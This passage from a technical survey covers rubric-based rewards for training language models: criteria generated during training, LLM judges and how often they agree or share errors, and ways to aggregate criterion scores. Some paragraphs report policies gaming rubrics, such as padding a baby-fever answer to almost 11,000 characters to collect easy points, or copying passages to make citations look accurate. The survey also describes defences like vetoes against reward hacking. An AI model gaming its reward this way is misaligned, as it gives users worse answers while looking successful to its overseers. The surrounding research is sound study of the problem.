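Reinterpretation is harder to assess. The participants who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what GPT-3.5 could do. If the fever rubric's writer noticed that most answers list only two warning signs and reduced the requirement from three to two, the new threshold might be more sensible, but it would be based partly on what the policy already tends to produce.

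### New criteria at every training step

Rezaei and colleagues automated the first kind of drift. In their method, OnlineRubrics, a model looks for missing criteria during training by comparing the policy's answers with those of a control model, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. For each prompt:

1. o3-mini reads eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from the control model. It lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
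2. A second call merges criteria that overlap, leaving about eight.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judges the answers on the human-written criteria and the new ones, and the policy learns from the combined score.

The list of new criteria starts empty at the next step, while the human rubric stays throughout. The table compares this method with other ways of training the same small model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are benchmarks in which a judge compares a model's answers with another model's. The length-controlled figure corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

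| Criteria used in training | Score on human rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human, plus a fixed general list | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human, plus criteria from pairs (previous policy) | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

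The first column is the most informative about drift because it uses human-written rubrics that never changed. Its results on held-out prompts show that the extra criteria did not improve the policy at the expense of the original ones. However, the same model judged the answers in training and in this test, so the policy may have learned some of that model's quirks. On AlpacaEval, the new criteria raised the win rate by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 after correcting for length.

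Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an incomplete rubric can mislead training. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and the rubric contains only some of them. Then

‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × ‖w_missing‖₁

where g is the average direction in which each reward pushes the policy, the square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and ‖w_missing‖₁ is the total size of the missing weights. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit. But the proof assumes that everything in the rubric belongs there, with the right weight and a correct verdict. A mistaken criterion introduces an error that the formula leaves out.

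Their own limewater example shows how that could happen. They describe the sentence "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable feature that the rubric fails to reward, but the sentence is false because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Comparing two answers can show that only one contains the sentence, but not whether it is true. They also instruct o3-mini not to use its own knowledge to introduce criteria, which keeps the new criteria relevant to the answers but makes such errors harder to catch.

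Some of the new criteria are also vague. For the glyoxal prompt, one requires the response to be "concise and focused", while others require precise reaction details, purification, monitoring and economic analysis. Since o3-mini can assign only positive weights, it has to phrase a criterion for a new fault as something to avoid. Judges sometimes score such negated criteria backwards, although the instructions for GPT-4.1-mini explain how to handle them.

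### Evolving rubrics in DR Tulu

For questions that require research, the rubric writer may also lack the facts. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations. They used GPT-4.1 to write the rubrics and gave it the results of several separate searches and a set of competing answers, neither of which the agent has when it writes an answer.

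Before training, GPT-4.1 writes an initial set of criteria for each question, using documents found through search. These *persistent* criteria stay in use throughout training. About 4,000 prompts taken from Rubrics as Rewards use that dataset's own rubrics instead. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's latest answers, the searches behind them and the current criteria, then adds *active* criteria. Positive ones reward strengths or relevant facts that the rubric had missed, and negative ones penalise bad behaviour, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate.

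To stop the list growing indefinitely, Shao and colleagues keep only the active criteria that best separate the current answers. They remove any criterion on which all the answers score the same, rank the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keep a fixed number from the top. With four answers, a criterion's standard deviation is 0.5 if two meet it and two fail, 0.43 if three meet it and one fails, and 0 if all four meet it or all four fail.

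Removing a criterion on which all answers score the same does no harm at that step, because it adds the same amount to every answer's reward, but it may matter later. If every answer avoids aspirin, an active criterion against aspirin is removed, and GPT-4.1 would have to detect the problem again if the policy started recommending it. A criterion that no answer meets yet, such as giving the correct dose, is also removed, even if it is the most important one. The persistent criteria prevent such losses only where the initial search produced the right criteria.

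The trained agent averaged 65.6 on four research benchmarks, compared with 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research and 50.0 for Tongyi DeepResearch, the best earlier open model of this kind. Some of the lead over open models comes from citations, which one benchmark scores directly and those models didn't provide. Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned version's scores by 6.4 to 16.0 points, depending on the benchmark. This training stage also rewarded correct formatting, searching and citation, so the gains don't show how much the evolving criteria contributed.

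### Coverage against a fixed target

A rubric that changes can cover faults that nobody foresaw, but its scores no longer mean the same thing from one step to the next. Both OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu divide an answer's weighted points by the most it could earn. On the original fever rubric, the dry answer gets 15/15, or 1, and the warm answer gets 9/15, or 0.6. A model comparing the two might add a 3-point criterion for advice on drinks, which only the warm answer gives. The dry answer's score then falls to 15/18, or 0.83, and the warm answer's rises to 12/18, or 0.67, although neither answer has changed.

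Changing the criteria during training does little harm to a single update, because all the answers to a prompt at one step are graded with the same rubric and the update depends on how each compares with the group's average. But it makes the rewards an unreliable record of progress, since a falling average could mean that the policy is getting worse or that the criteria are getting harder. The results on unchanged human rubrics are therefore more convincing than a rising training reward would be.

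When criteria change during training, control over the target also shifts from people to the model that writes the criteria. OnlineRubrics uses each of 1,500 everyday prompts three times and adds about eight new criteria each time. This produces roughly 36,000 criteria, more than twice as many as the annotators wrote, and no one could review them all during training. By contrast, EvalGen's users knew when they had changed their minds and could correct their earlier grades.

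Both methods limit the risk by keeping a core set of criteria fixed. OnlineRubrics keeps a human rubric, so new criteria can add to what people asked for or reduce its weight, but never remove it. In DR Tulu, a model wrote most of the core criteria, and any mistake in them persists throughout training.

A developer who revises an evaluation rubric to cover a new kind of fault can score older models' saved answers again under the new version. This takes extra work, but it keeps their scores comparable with those of newer models. The developer can't revise rewards already used in training this way, because the policy has changed in response to them.

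## Models that score each criterion

OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu add criteria during training, so they need a judge that can apply a criterion as soon as a model has written it, such as a language model that reads the criterion as text. Earlier reward models that scored several attributes had a fixed output for each one, learned from ratings, so they could not score a newly written criterion right away.

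### A fixed output for each attribute

Fine-Grained RLHF (Wu et al., 2023) replaced the single preference reward model with three. For long answers to questions, one model scored phrases for irrelevance and repetition, one scored sentences for factual errors, and one scored the whole answer for missing information. The policy could therefore receive a penalty close to the fault, much as an MQM annotator marks an error where it occurs.

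Later models predict several attributes at once. HelpSteer2, a dataset that Nvidia released in 2024, contains people's ratings of chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM, a reward model from the same year, has 19 outputs, including honesty, verbosity and safety. As *reward-lens* (2026) describes it, a language model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, which is its internal state at the end of the text. Each attribute k has its own list of weights, w_k, and its score is

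s_k = w_k · h

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training adjusts the weights until the scores come close to the ratings. A further component combines the 19 scores into one reward, in proportions that depend on the prompt.

The definition of each attribute appears only in the raters' instructions, so the model learns the raters' interpretation of it. Developers therefore have to settle the definitions before they collect ratings, and if they change one, they need new ratings. Raters also have to distinguish the attributes from one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2, which means that one accounts for about 88% of the variation in the other. Two outputs trained on those ratings would be nearly identical. ArmoRM has two outputs named helpfulness because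 it was trained on two datasets that define the word differently.

Researchers still build on this design. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains a small policy on preferences derived from pairs of ArmoRM's attributes, then tests it on five attributes, three of which were not used in training. *UniARM* (2026) proposes a single reward model for several dimensions, whereas an earlier method, GenARM, needed separate models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. But none of these models' scores is specifically about aspirin, so a developer who used one of the models on the fever question would have to hope that the safety or harmlessness score fell when an answer recommended it.

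### A judge that reads the criterion

Prometheus, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the criterion's definition as part of its input. They had GPT-4 write about a thousand scoring rubrics, along with answers and feedback, and trained an open model on this data. The model is given an instruction, an answer, a reference answer and a description of each score from 1 to 5, then writes feedback and gives a score. Users can supply a rubric that was not in its training data. Most of the other judges in this section are general-purpose models prompted to do the same task.

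Some newer reward models also accept a written description of the quality to be scored. *RLBFF* (2025) converts people's written comments on answers into principles, each marked yes or no for whether the answer fulfils it, and trains reward models on these labels. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses a few examples to adjust a model's internal activity without any training. It then asks the model whether an answer meets the criterion and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

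A judge that accepts any criterion may still do better on those it has trained on. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework for rubric judging and tests it on RiceChem, a set of 1,240 student answers to four university chemistry questions. Teaching assistants had decided which of 27 criteria the answers met. In earlier work, a small model fine-tuned on verdicts for all four questions matched 86.8% of held-out verdicts, but only 61% to 69% when it was trained on three questions and tested on the fourth. In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash matched 78.0% with no training on the task and 80.7% with five graded examples. The fine-tuned model may be the better choice for a rubric that will stay the same for years, but it isn't for rubrics that change with every prompt.

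A judge of this kind has only the criterion's wording to go on, so it can miss a rule that human graders take for granted. One RiceChem criterion gives a point for partially explaining how potential energy relates to ionisation energy, and another gives two points for explaining it fully. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the teaching assistants on the partial criterion for 5 of 32 answers, a kappa of −0.385. Rao and Callison-Burch report that the judge awarded partial credit where the teaching assistants had not. The assistants had marked 42% of all answers as full explanations and 17% as partial ones, so they probably used "partially" only for answers that fell short of the full mark. The criterion doesn't state that rule, and its literal wording also covers full explanations.

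### One judging call

In Autorubric, each call to the judge concerns one answer and one criterion. For the warm answer to the fever question and criterion C, the call would contain:

1. *General instructions.* The judge has to decide whether the thing the criterion describes is present, without letting the answer's overall quality influence it. It should be strict about facts but flexible about wording.
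2. *The criterion and its type.* Here the criterion is "recommends aspirin", and its type is negative, meaning that it describes a fault.
3. *The prompt and the answer.* The judge sees the parent's question and the full text of the warm answer.

The judge replies with a verdict, in this case "met", and an explanation of one or two sentences that cites the answer, perhaps the line about aspirin. The software then applies the weight of −6. If the answer had warned the parent never to give aspirin, the right verdict would be "unmet", and the instructions cover this case explicitly. The judge can also reply that it cannot assess the criterion, for example because an attachment is missing. By default, the software leaves that criterion out of the score.

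The judge's reply gives the verdict before the explanation, whereas Prometheus writes its feedback first. The explanation therefore can't have influenced the verdict unless the judge reasoned before replying. Rao and Callison-Burch call such explanations rationalisations after the fact and don't consider them a substitute for human review. They can still be useful. In one demonstration, a model used the failed criteria to rewrite another model's instructions for reviewing scientific papers, and the average rubric score of the reviews rose from 0.47 to 0.85. With a different grader and new reviews, the rise was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.74.

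### Small judges for training

Training needs a great many verdicts. Eight answers to one prompt, judged on ten criteria each, take 80 calls. Xie and colleagues therefore tested how small a judge can be, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They obtained verdicts in three ways:

- *Written verdict.* The model writes whether the answer meets the criterion.
- *Probabilities.* The score comes from the model's probabilities for replying "Yes" and "No", as in UniEval.
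- *Probe.* A simple classifier reads the model's internal state after the model has processed the prompt, answer and criterion. The model itself doesn't change.

The probe is structured much like one of ArmoRM's outputs, with a list of weights applied to an internal state. But for the probe, the text that produced the state includes the criterion, so the same weights can be used for every criterion.

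Xie and colleagues trained the probes on GPT-4o's verdicts for 1,000 science questions and tested all three methods on another 300. Each test question had two answers, which gave 4,518 verdicts. The table shows each method's macro F1, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts.

| Model size | Written verdict | Probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
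| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

If three-quarters of the correct verdicts were "yes", a judge that always answered "yes" would score 0.43, so the smallest models' written verdicts may be worth very little. The probes had an advantage because only they had been trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. But when Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model on such verdicts too, its written verdicts reached only 0.708. The model's internal state seems to contain the information needed for a correct verdict even when its written verdict is wrong.

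The probes perform worse outside their training data. The 1.7-billion probe scored 0.741 on answers written by other models. In a separate test, a probe trained on science criteria scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine.

Xie and colleagues then used the judges to train a 4-billion-parameter policy. Its score on the science rubrics rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the 1.7-billion probe as judge, and to 0.594 with written verdicts from the 8-billion model. The written verdicts took 10.7 times as much judging time, but the whole training run took only 1.26 times as long, because judging runs in parallel and is one part of the work.

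GPT-4o both supplied the probe's training labels and graded the trained policies, so the comparison favours the probe. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy's answers to the untrained model's in 72 of 100 cases, but they did not compare it with the policy trained on written verdicts. The larger probes agreed better with GPT-4o but trained worse policies, which scored 0.588 with the 4-billion-parameter probe and 0.506 with the 8-billion-parameter probe. Xie and colleagues suggest that these probes gave too many answers nearly the same extreme score, which left the policies little difference to learn from.

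### One call for each criterion or one for the whole rubric

Scoring each criterion in a separate call is meant to stop a judge's impression on one criterion from affecting the next. Separate calls cost more, but the increase is smaller than the number of calls suggests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch had three inexpensive language models judge 1,021 items, such as essays and chatbot replies, both with one call per criterion and with all criteria in a single call. One call per criterion took 5,003 requests.

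Scoring each criterion in a separate call cost $1.84 with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with $1.01 for scoring the whole rubric in one call. The costs were $20.59 and $11.52 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and $4.18 and $3.40 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The difference is limited because most of the cost comes from the judge's output, and the judge has to reason about and explain every criterion either way. Some providers also charge less for repeated instructions. The gap widens with longer rubrics. With Gemini, separate calls cost 1.33 times as much on items with about two criteria and 2.47 times as much on items with ten.

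Judging a whole rubric in one call, rather than each criterion in a separate call, seems to have little effect on these models' accuracy. Compared with Jev, a cheaper kind of judge whose verdicts were the same in both cases, the language models were significantly more accurate in 4 of 27 comparisons with separate calls and in 3 with whole rubrics. They were significantly less accurate in 4 either way. By contrast, Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agreement with experts on InfoBench fell sharply when it answered all the questions at once. The newer judges reason before they reply and had to explain each verdict, which may help them judge each criterion independently, but the two studies also used different data.

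Scoring the whole rubric in one call also risks losing every verdict for an answer if the reply fails. Five failed DeepSeek requests lost 24 verdicts. For a fever rubric with three criteria, a separate call for each criterion is a modest expense. A developer with longer rubrics and millions of answers could first compare both methods on a sample that people have graded.

### Where judges disagree

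How well judges agree depends heavily on the criterion and the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered six short yes-or-no questions about each of GPT-4o-mini's responses to two sets of prompts, such as whether the response was safe. One set had 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the other had 56 prompts about violence, crime and similar harms. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the judges for the English responses.

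| Criterion | Decisions and regulated advice | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Warnings | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The judges' verdicts on the safety of advice matched about 74% of the time, which was no better than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe, and the reason given in its explanations was that a language model should not give such advice at all. That is a defensible reading of "safe", and the question's wording allowed it. Responses about violence were mostly refusals or standard disclaimers, which are easier to judge, so the subject alone may not explain the difference in agreement. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right.

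Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether judges agree on the criteria that matter most. They used ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions about AI research and 931 criteria. Experts weighted the criteria from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged reports from three research agents on every criterion, giving 2,793 pairs of verdicts. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the two judges.

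| Reports from | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.412 | 0.542 | 0.558 |
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.417 | 0.389 | 0.314 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.569 | 0.707 | 0.644 |
| All three | 0.477 | 0.566 | 0.532 |

Overall, agreement was lowest on the least important criteria. But for Gemini DeepResearch, which both judges ranked first, agreement fell as the criteria became more important. The judges agreed most about Grok3, the weakest of the three, perhaps because clear omissions are easier to recognise than partial successes. The policy's answers should improve during training, so they may become harder to judge.

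In 75% of the 600 disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash judged the criterion met and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, so much of the disagreement comes from Sonnet being stricter. Both judges ranked the three agents in the same order overall, but they agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 individual questions. The type of criterion may affect disagreement more than its weight does. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, such as assessing strengths and limitations, compared with 21.5% of all verdicts. These categories are rough because Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword. None of these figures measures agreement with people.

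### Where judges make the same mistakes

If judges made unrelated mistakes, a developer could run several and take a vote. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests this idea with judges of very different design. A *decision model* reads an answer and its criteria and returns a probability for each permitted verdict, without writing text. The study used two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, alongside the three inexpensive language models. Its 5,003 verdicts came from seven public datasets with human ratings, and every judge received the same criterion texts.

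Jev cost about six cents for the whole set. The language models cost 29 to 325 times as much with separate calls, but accuracy was often similar. More surprisingly, the judges agreed closely with one another when they differed from people. The table shows quadratic-weighted kappa, averaged over Jev and the three language models, for the seven groups of items rated mostly on graded scales. This measure counts a difference of two levels four times as much as a difference of one.

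| Items | Judges with one another | Judges with people |
|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Replies about a topic (USR) | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Replies in character (USR) | 0.61 | 0.50 |

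The researchers examined the 12 wrong verdicts that Jev had given most confidently in each group, 84 in all. The three language models gave the same answer as Jev in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these items, or 96.0%. If errors were unrelated, the researchers estimated that this would happen 50.3% of the time, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human rating. For Decider's most confident errors, the models gave the same answer as Decider 86.5% of the time, compared with an expected 47.9%.

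Some of these "errors" may be reasonable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. But the judges also made the same errors as each other on items where the raters were unanimous, and more expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

People gave 36.3% of their essay scores at the top two levels, while neither Jev nor any of the language models gave more than 4.2% of theirs at those levels. The wording of the criteria may be one cause. The human raters had their own instructions, and the criterion texts given to the judges may have left out some of the raters' conventions. The study offers this only as a possible explanation, and Decider's results don't fit it. With the same texts, Decider in one of its modes matched the human essay scores exactly 51.0% of the time, close to the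 51.4% at which raters matched one another.

A little arithmetic shows why voting doesn't help with shared errors. Suppose three judges are each right with probability p and make unrelated mistakes. The majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is about 0.90 when p is 0.8. Now suppose each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but on 15% of the answers all three make the same mistake. The majority is right only about 84% of the time, and no number of further judges of this kind could raise that above 85%. On the shared mistakes, the vote is unanimous and wrong. The tenfold overdose that criterion A lets through would produce exactly this result.

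The study's votes support this, since no panel that took the middle verdict of Jev or Decider and the three language models was significantly more accurate than its best member. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated *cascades*, in which a decision model keeps its confident verdicts and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. Cascades with the inexpensive language models often cut costs by more than half, but they beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. A cascade can improve on its second judge only by keeping verdicts that the first gets right and the second would get wrong, and Jev produced few of those.

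Voting can also fail when judges differ in ability. In a single run on synthetic chatbot conversations with six criteria each, Autorubric's panel of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.1 8B matched 57.1% of the reference labels, while Gemini alone matched 60.4%. When judges interpret a criterion differently, as they did with the safety of financial advice, a vote selects the most common interpretation. If the six judges in that study had voted, Claude Haiku 4.5's stricter interpretation would usually have been outvoted, even if the developer had intended it.

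## Combining criterion scores into one reward

Even if every verdict on a fever answer is correct, the developer must combine three results into one number for training. Most developers add up points. They still have to decide how a fault should count, whether a good mark on one criterion can make up for failing another, and where the weights come from.

### Two ways to count a fault

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual weighted sum as

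reward = (total points of the criteria the answer meets, including negative ones) / (total of the positive points)

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. HealthBench also lets faults subtract points and divides by the positive points alone. The fever rubric has 15 positive points, so an answer that gives a dose but recommends aspirin scores (10 − 6)/15, or 0.27.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead words each fault as something to avoid, such as "The response avoids misinformation", and awards points for avoiding it. Criterion C becomes "does not recommend aspirin" and is worth 6 points, which raises the total to 21. The same answer now scores 10/21, or 0.48.

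| Answer | Faults subtract (out of 15) | Avoiding faults earns points (out of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry answer: dose and warning signs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Warm answer: dose, warning signs and aspirin | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Dose and aspirin | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Empty answer | 0 | 0.29 |
| Aspirin and nothing else | 0 (−0.40 before the limit) | 0 |

Under the second rule, an empty answer scores 0.29 for not recommending aspirin. The more faults a rubric lists, the higher a nearly empty answer can score. Under the first rule, an empty answer scores 0, but the limit at 0 removes part of the penalty for faults. An answer that only recommends aspirin gets the same reward as an empty one, so training does not favor the harmless answer.

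The choice of rule often matters less in training than it appears to from the table. Without the limit at 0, the second score is (15 × the first score + 6)/21, so both rules rank the answers to a prompt in the same order. Many developers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This cancels the added 6 and the change of scale. The difference matters when a limit applies, when a developer averages scores over prompts with different numbers of faults, or when the rubric score is only one part of the reward. It can also matter if the judge gets negated criteria backwards, as in Han and Kim's example.

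*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses a formula to convert the second rule into the first. The judge marks whether the answer avoids each fault, and the formula subtracts the points available for avoiding faults. For the fever rubric, it subtracts 6 from the answer's total and divides by the remaining 15 available points, so the empty answer scores 0 again.

### Vetoes and groups of criteria

Under both rules, the warm answer gets more than half of the available reward despite recommending aspirin. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation and gives a similar example. A policy trained on a weighted sum replied to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One required that the advice to see a doctor not be hidden in a long text. If a reminder about drinks earns as much as the decision to send the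 child to hospital, a policy can earn the easy points without making that decision.

A *veto* prevents this by making some criteria compulsory. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on banking tasks, uses

reward = G × (weights of the criteria met) / (weights of all criteria)

where G is 1 if the answer meets every mandatory criterion and 0 if it fails any of them. If avoiding aspirin is mandatory, the warm answer scores 0. *CARE* (2026) reserves vetoes for criteria that guard against reward hacking, while *V-Rubrics* (2026), which deals with questions about images, lets a confirmed fault cancel the credit for everything else. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is slightly more lenient. One failed essential criterion sets the reward to 0, and so do two that the answer only partly meets, but a single partly met criterion does not.

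Vetoes discard information. The warm answer and an answer that says only "give aspirin" both score 0, so the policy can't learn that one is more useful than the other. If every answer to a prompt fails a mandatory criterion, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Vetoes also make the judge's mistakes more damaging. Suppose a rubric has five mandatory criteria and the judge wrongly fails a good answer on each of them 5% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, about 23% of perfect answers score 0 (1 − 0.95⁵). Vetoes are therefore best kept for faults that are both serious and easy to recognise. Recommending aspirin probably qualifies, but failing "clear and well-organised communication" does not.

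*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a compromise called ProRubric. A model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, but points still add up across groups. In the fever rubric, the dose and the ban on aspirin could form a treatment group worth 16 points, and the warning signs a second group worth 5. The warm answer would score 5/21, or 0.24. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, which cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

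To isolate the effect of aggregation, the researchers trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on identically worded medical criteria and varied only how they turned the criteria into a reward. A language model scored the trained models on separate criteria written by physicians. The average score was 26.0 with the weighted sum, 34.9 with grouped criteria and 36.7 when the training judge gave one score for the whole list. Before this training, the model scored 54.1, so changing the aggregation reduced the damage but did not remove it.

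The number of groups also matters. With all of ProRubric's criteria in a single group, every answer got the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of answers used in training, so those sets gave the policy no differences in reward to learn from.

Other methods try to represent how criteria depend on one another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that a plain sum treats the rubric as an unordered checklist. It links related criteria in a graph and uses those links to adjust the judge's scores before summing them. An answer that explained how to measure out the syrup could then lose credit for the explanation if the dose was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) combines vetoes with rewards that level off once a quality is good enough, so that the policy gains little by perfecting one quality and neglecting the rest.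 These rules can describe a good answer more accurately than a sum, but someone has to specify the links and thresholds for each kind of prompt.

### One score for the whole rubric

A developer can also let the judge combine the criteria, which Gunjal and colleagues call *implicit aggregation*. The judge receives the prompt, the answer and all the criteria, each labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. It gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. For their *explicit* version, a weighted sum, the researchers chose weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

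Implicit aggregation doesn't require anyone to set exact relative weights, such as making an essential criterion worth 1.4 times as much as an important one. The judge can also consider combinations that a sum ignores. For example, it might give no credit for a detailed dosing schedule if the medicine is aspirin. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed sums as potentially brittle, and the single rating gave somewhat better results in their training runs.

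They also acknowledge that explicit weights are easier to interpret. Like a preference reward model's score, a single rating doesn't show how much the aspirin lowered the warm answer's score. The judge may also treat the aspirin as disqualifying in one answer and as a minor flaw in the next, and the ratings alone wouldn't show the change.

### Weights nobody wrote down

A criterion's influence also depends on both its written weight and how the judge scores it. Many judges return a graded score, such as the probability that the answer meets the criterion, and these scores are spread further apart for some criteria than for others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *reward gain* as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average for answers that don't. The criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied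 by this gain.

Suppose a judge's scores for the dose average 0.9 when the dose is correct and 0.1 when it isn't. Its scores for the warning signs, which are harder to assess, average 0.6 when an answer meets that criterion and 0.4 when it doesn't. The gains, meaning the differences between these averages, are 0.8 for the dose and 0.2 for the warning signs. Multiplying them by their weights of 10 and 5 gives 8 and 1, so the dose counts eight times as much as the warning signs instead of twice as much. Yes-or-no verdicts don't solve the problem, because a judge that often misses a fault also gives that criterion a smaller gain.

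Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain is the obvious correction, but it can make rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. On one dataset, it lowered the share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly, by number of criteria met, from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random error in the judge's scores, so the least reliable criteria become noisier. Fan and colleagues' own method instead limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers, and it ranked answers more accurately than the other methods they compared.

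Another approach is to learn the weights. ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 attribute scores, combines them as

reward = g₁(x)s₁ + g₂(x)s₂ + … + g₁₉(x)s₁₉

where s₁ to s₁₉ are the scores and each g(x) is a weight that depends on the prompt x. A small *gating* network produces these weights. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced ArmoRM, this network has three hidden layers and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers while the underlying language model stays fixed. It could learn to give safety a large weight for a question about a child's fever and a small one for a request for a limerick.

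The gate's only input is the prompt, so it applies the same weights to both fever answers and can't adjust them for the aspirin in one answer. The weights also inherit any bias in people's choices. A developer can inspect the weights for a given prompt, but no doctor has approved them.

Fan and Yoon keep more control over weights that change during training. They sort criteria into four classes, from nice-to-have to contraindication, and shift weight towards the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. Two constraints keep each weight close to its starting value and stop a nice-to-have from outweighing a comparable must-have. If the policy always gave a dose but often omitted the warning signs, the criterion for warning signs would gain weight within those limits.

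### Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani and colleagues drop the assigned points from the reward altogether. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, adapts *item response theory*, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability from a set of right and wrong responses. It treats each answer as a student and each criterion as a test question. The model assumes that an answer has one underlying quality, z, and that

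P(the answer meets criterion j) = Φ(a_j(z − b_j))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The *difficulty*, b_j, is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The *discrimination*, a_j, is how sharply that chance rises with quality. The reward is the value of z that best fits the whole pattern of verdicts, given a prior belief that z is normally distributed around 0.

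Suppose two criteria both have a difficulty of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5. One answer meets only the first criterion, and another meets only the second. With an equally weighted sum, the two answers tie. With a prior variance of 1, the first answer gets a reward of about 0.36 and the second about −0.36, because the first criterion better separates good answers from poor ones.

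A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and criterion, so the method can handle new rubrics. The network keeps learning from the verdicts on the policy's latest answers, because a criterion that once seemed hard can become easy as the policy improves.

All this assumes that the criteria measure one shared quality. Yazdani and colleagues also assume that two verdicts on an answer are unrelated once its quality is known. When they checked, the estimated quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. Most of the remaining dependence was between verdicts on similarly worded criteria.

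The first assumption causes more difficulty for safety. If otherwise good answers recommend aspirin as often as poor ones do, the verdict on criterion C is weak evidence of the shared quality. The criterion would have low discrimination and hardly affect the reward, even though the rubric's author gave it 6 points. Discrimination measures how well a criterion separates better answers from worse ones, not how much harm follows from failing it. Yazdani and colleagues limit their claims to rubrics with a shared target, and suggest modelling several qualities when a rubric involves trade-offs.

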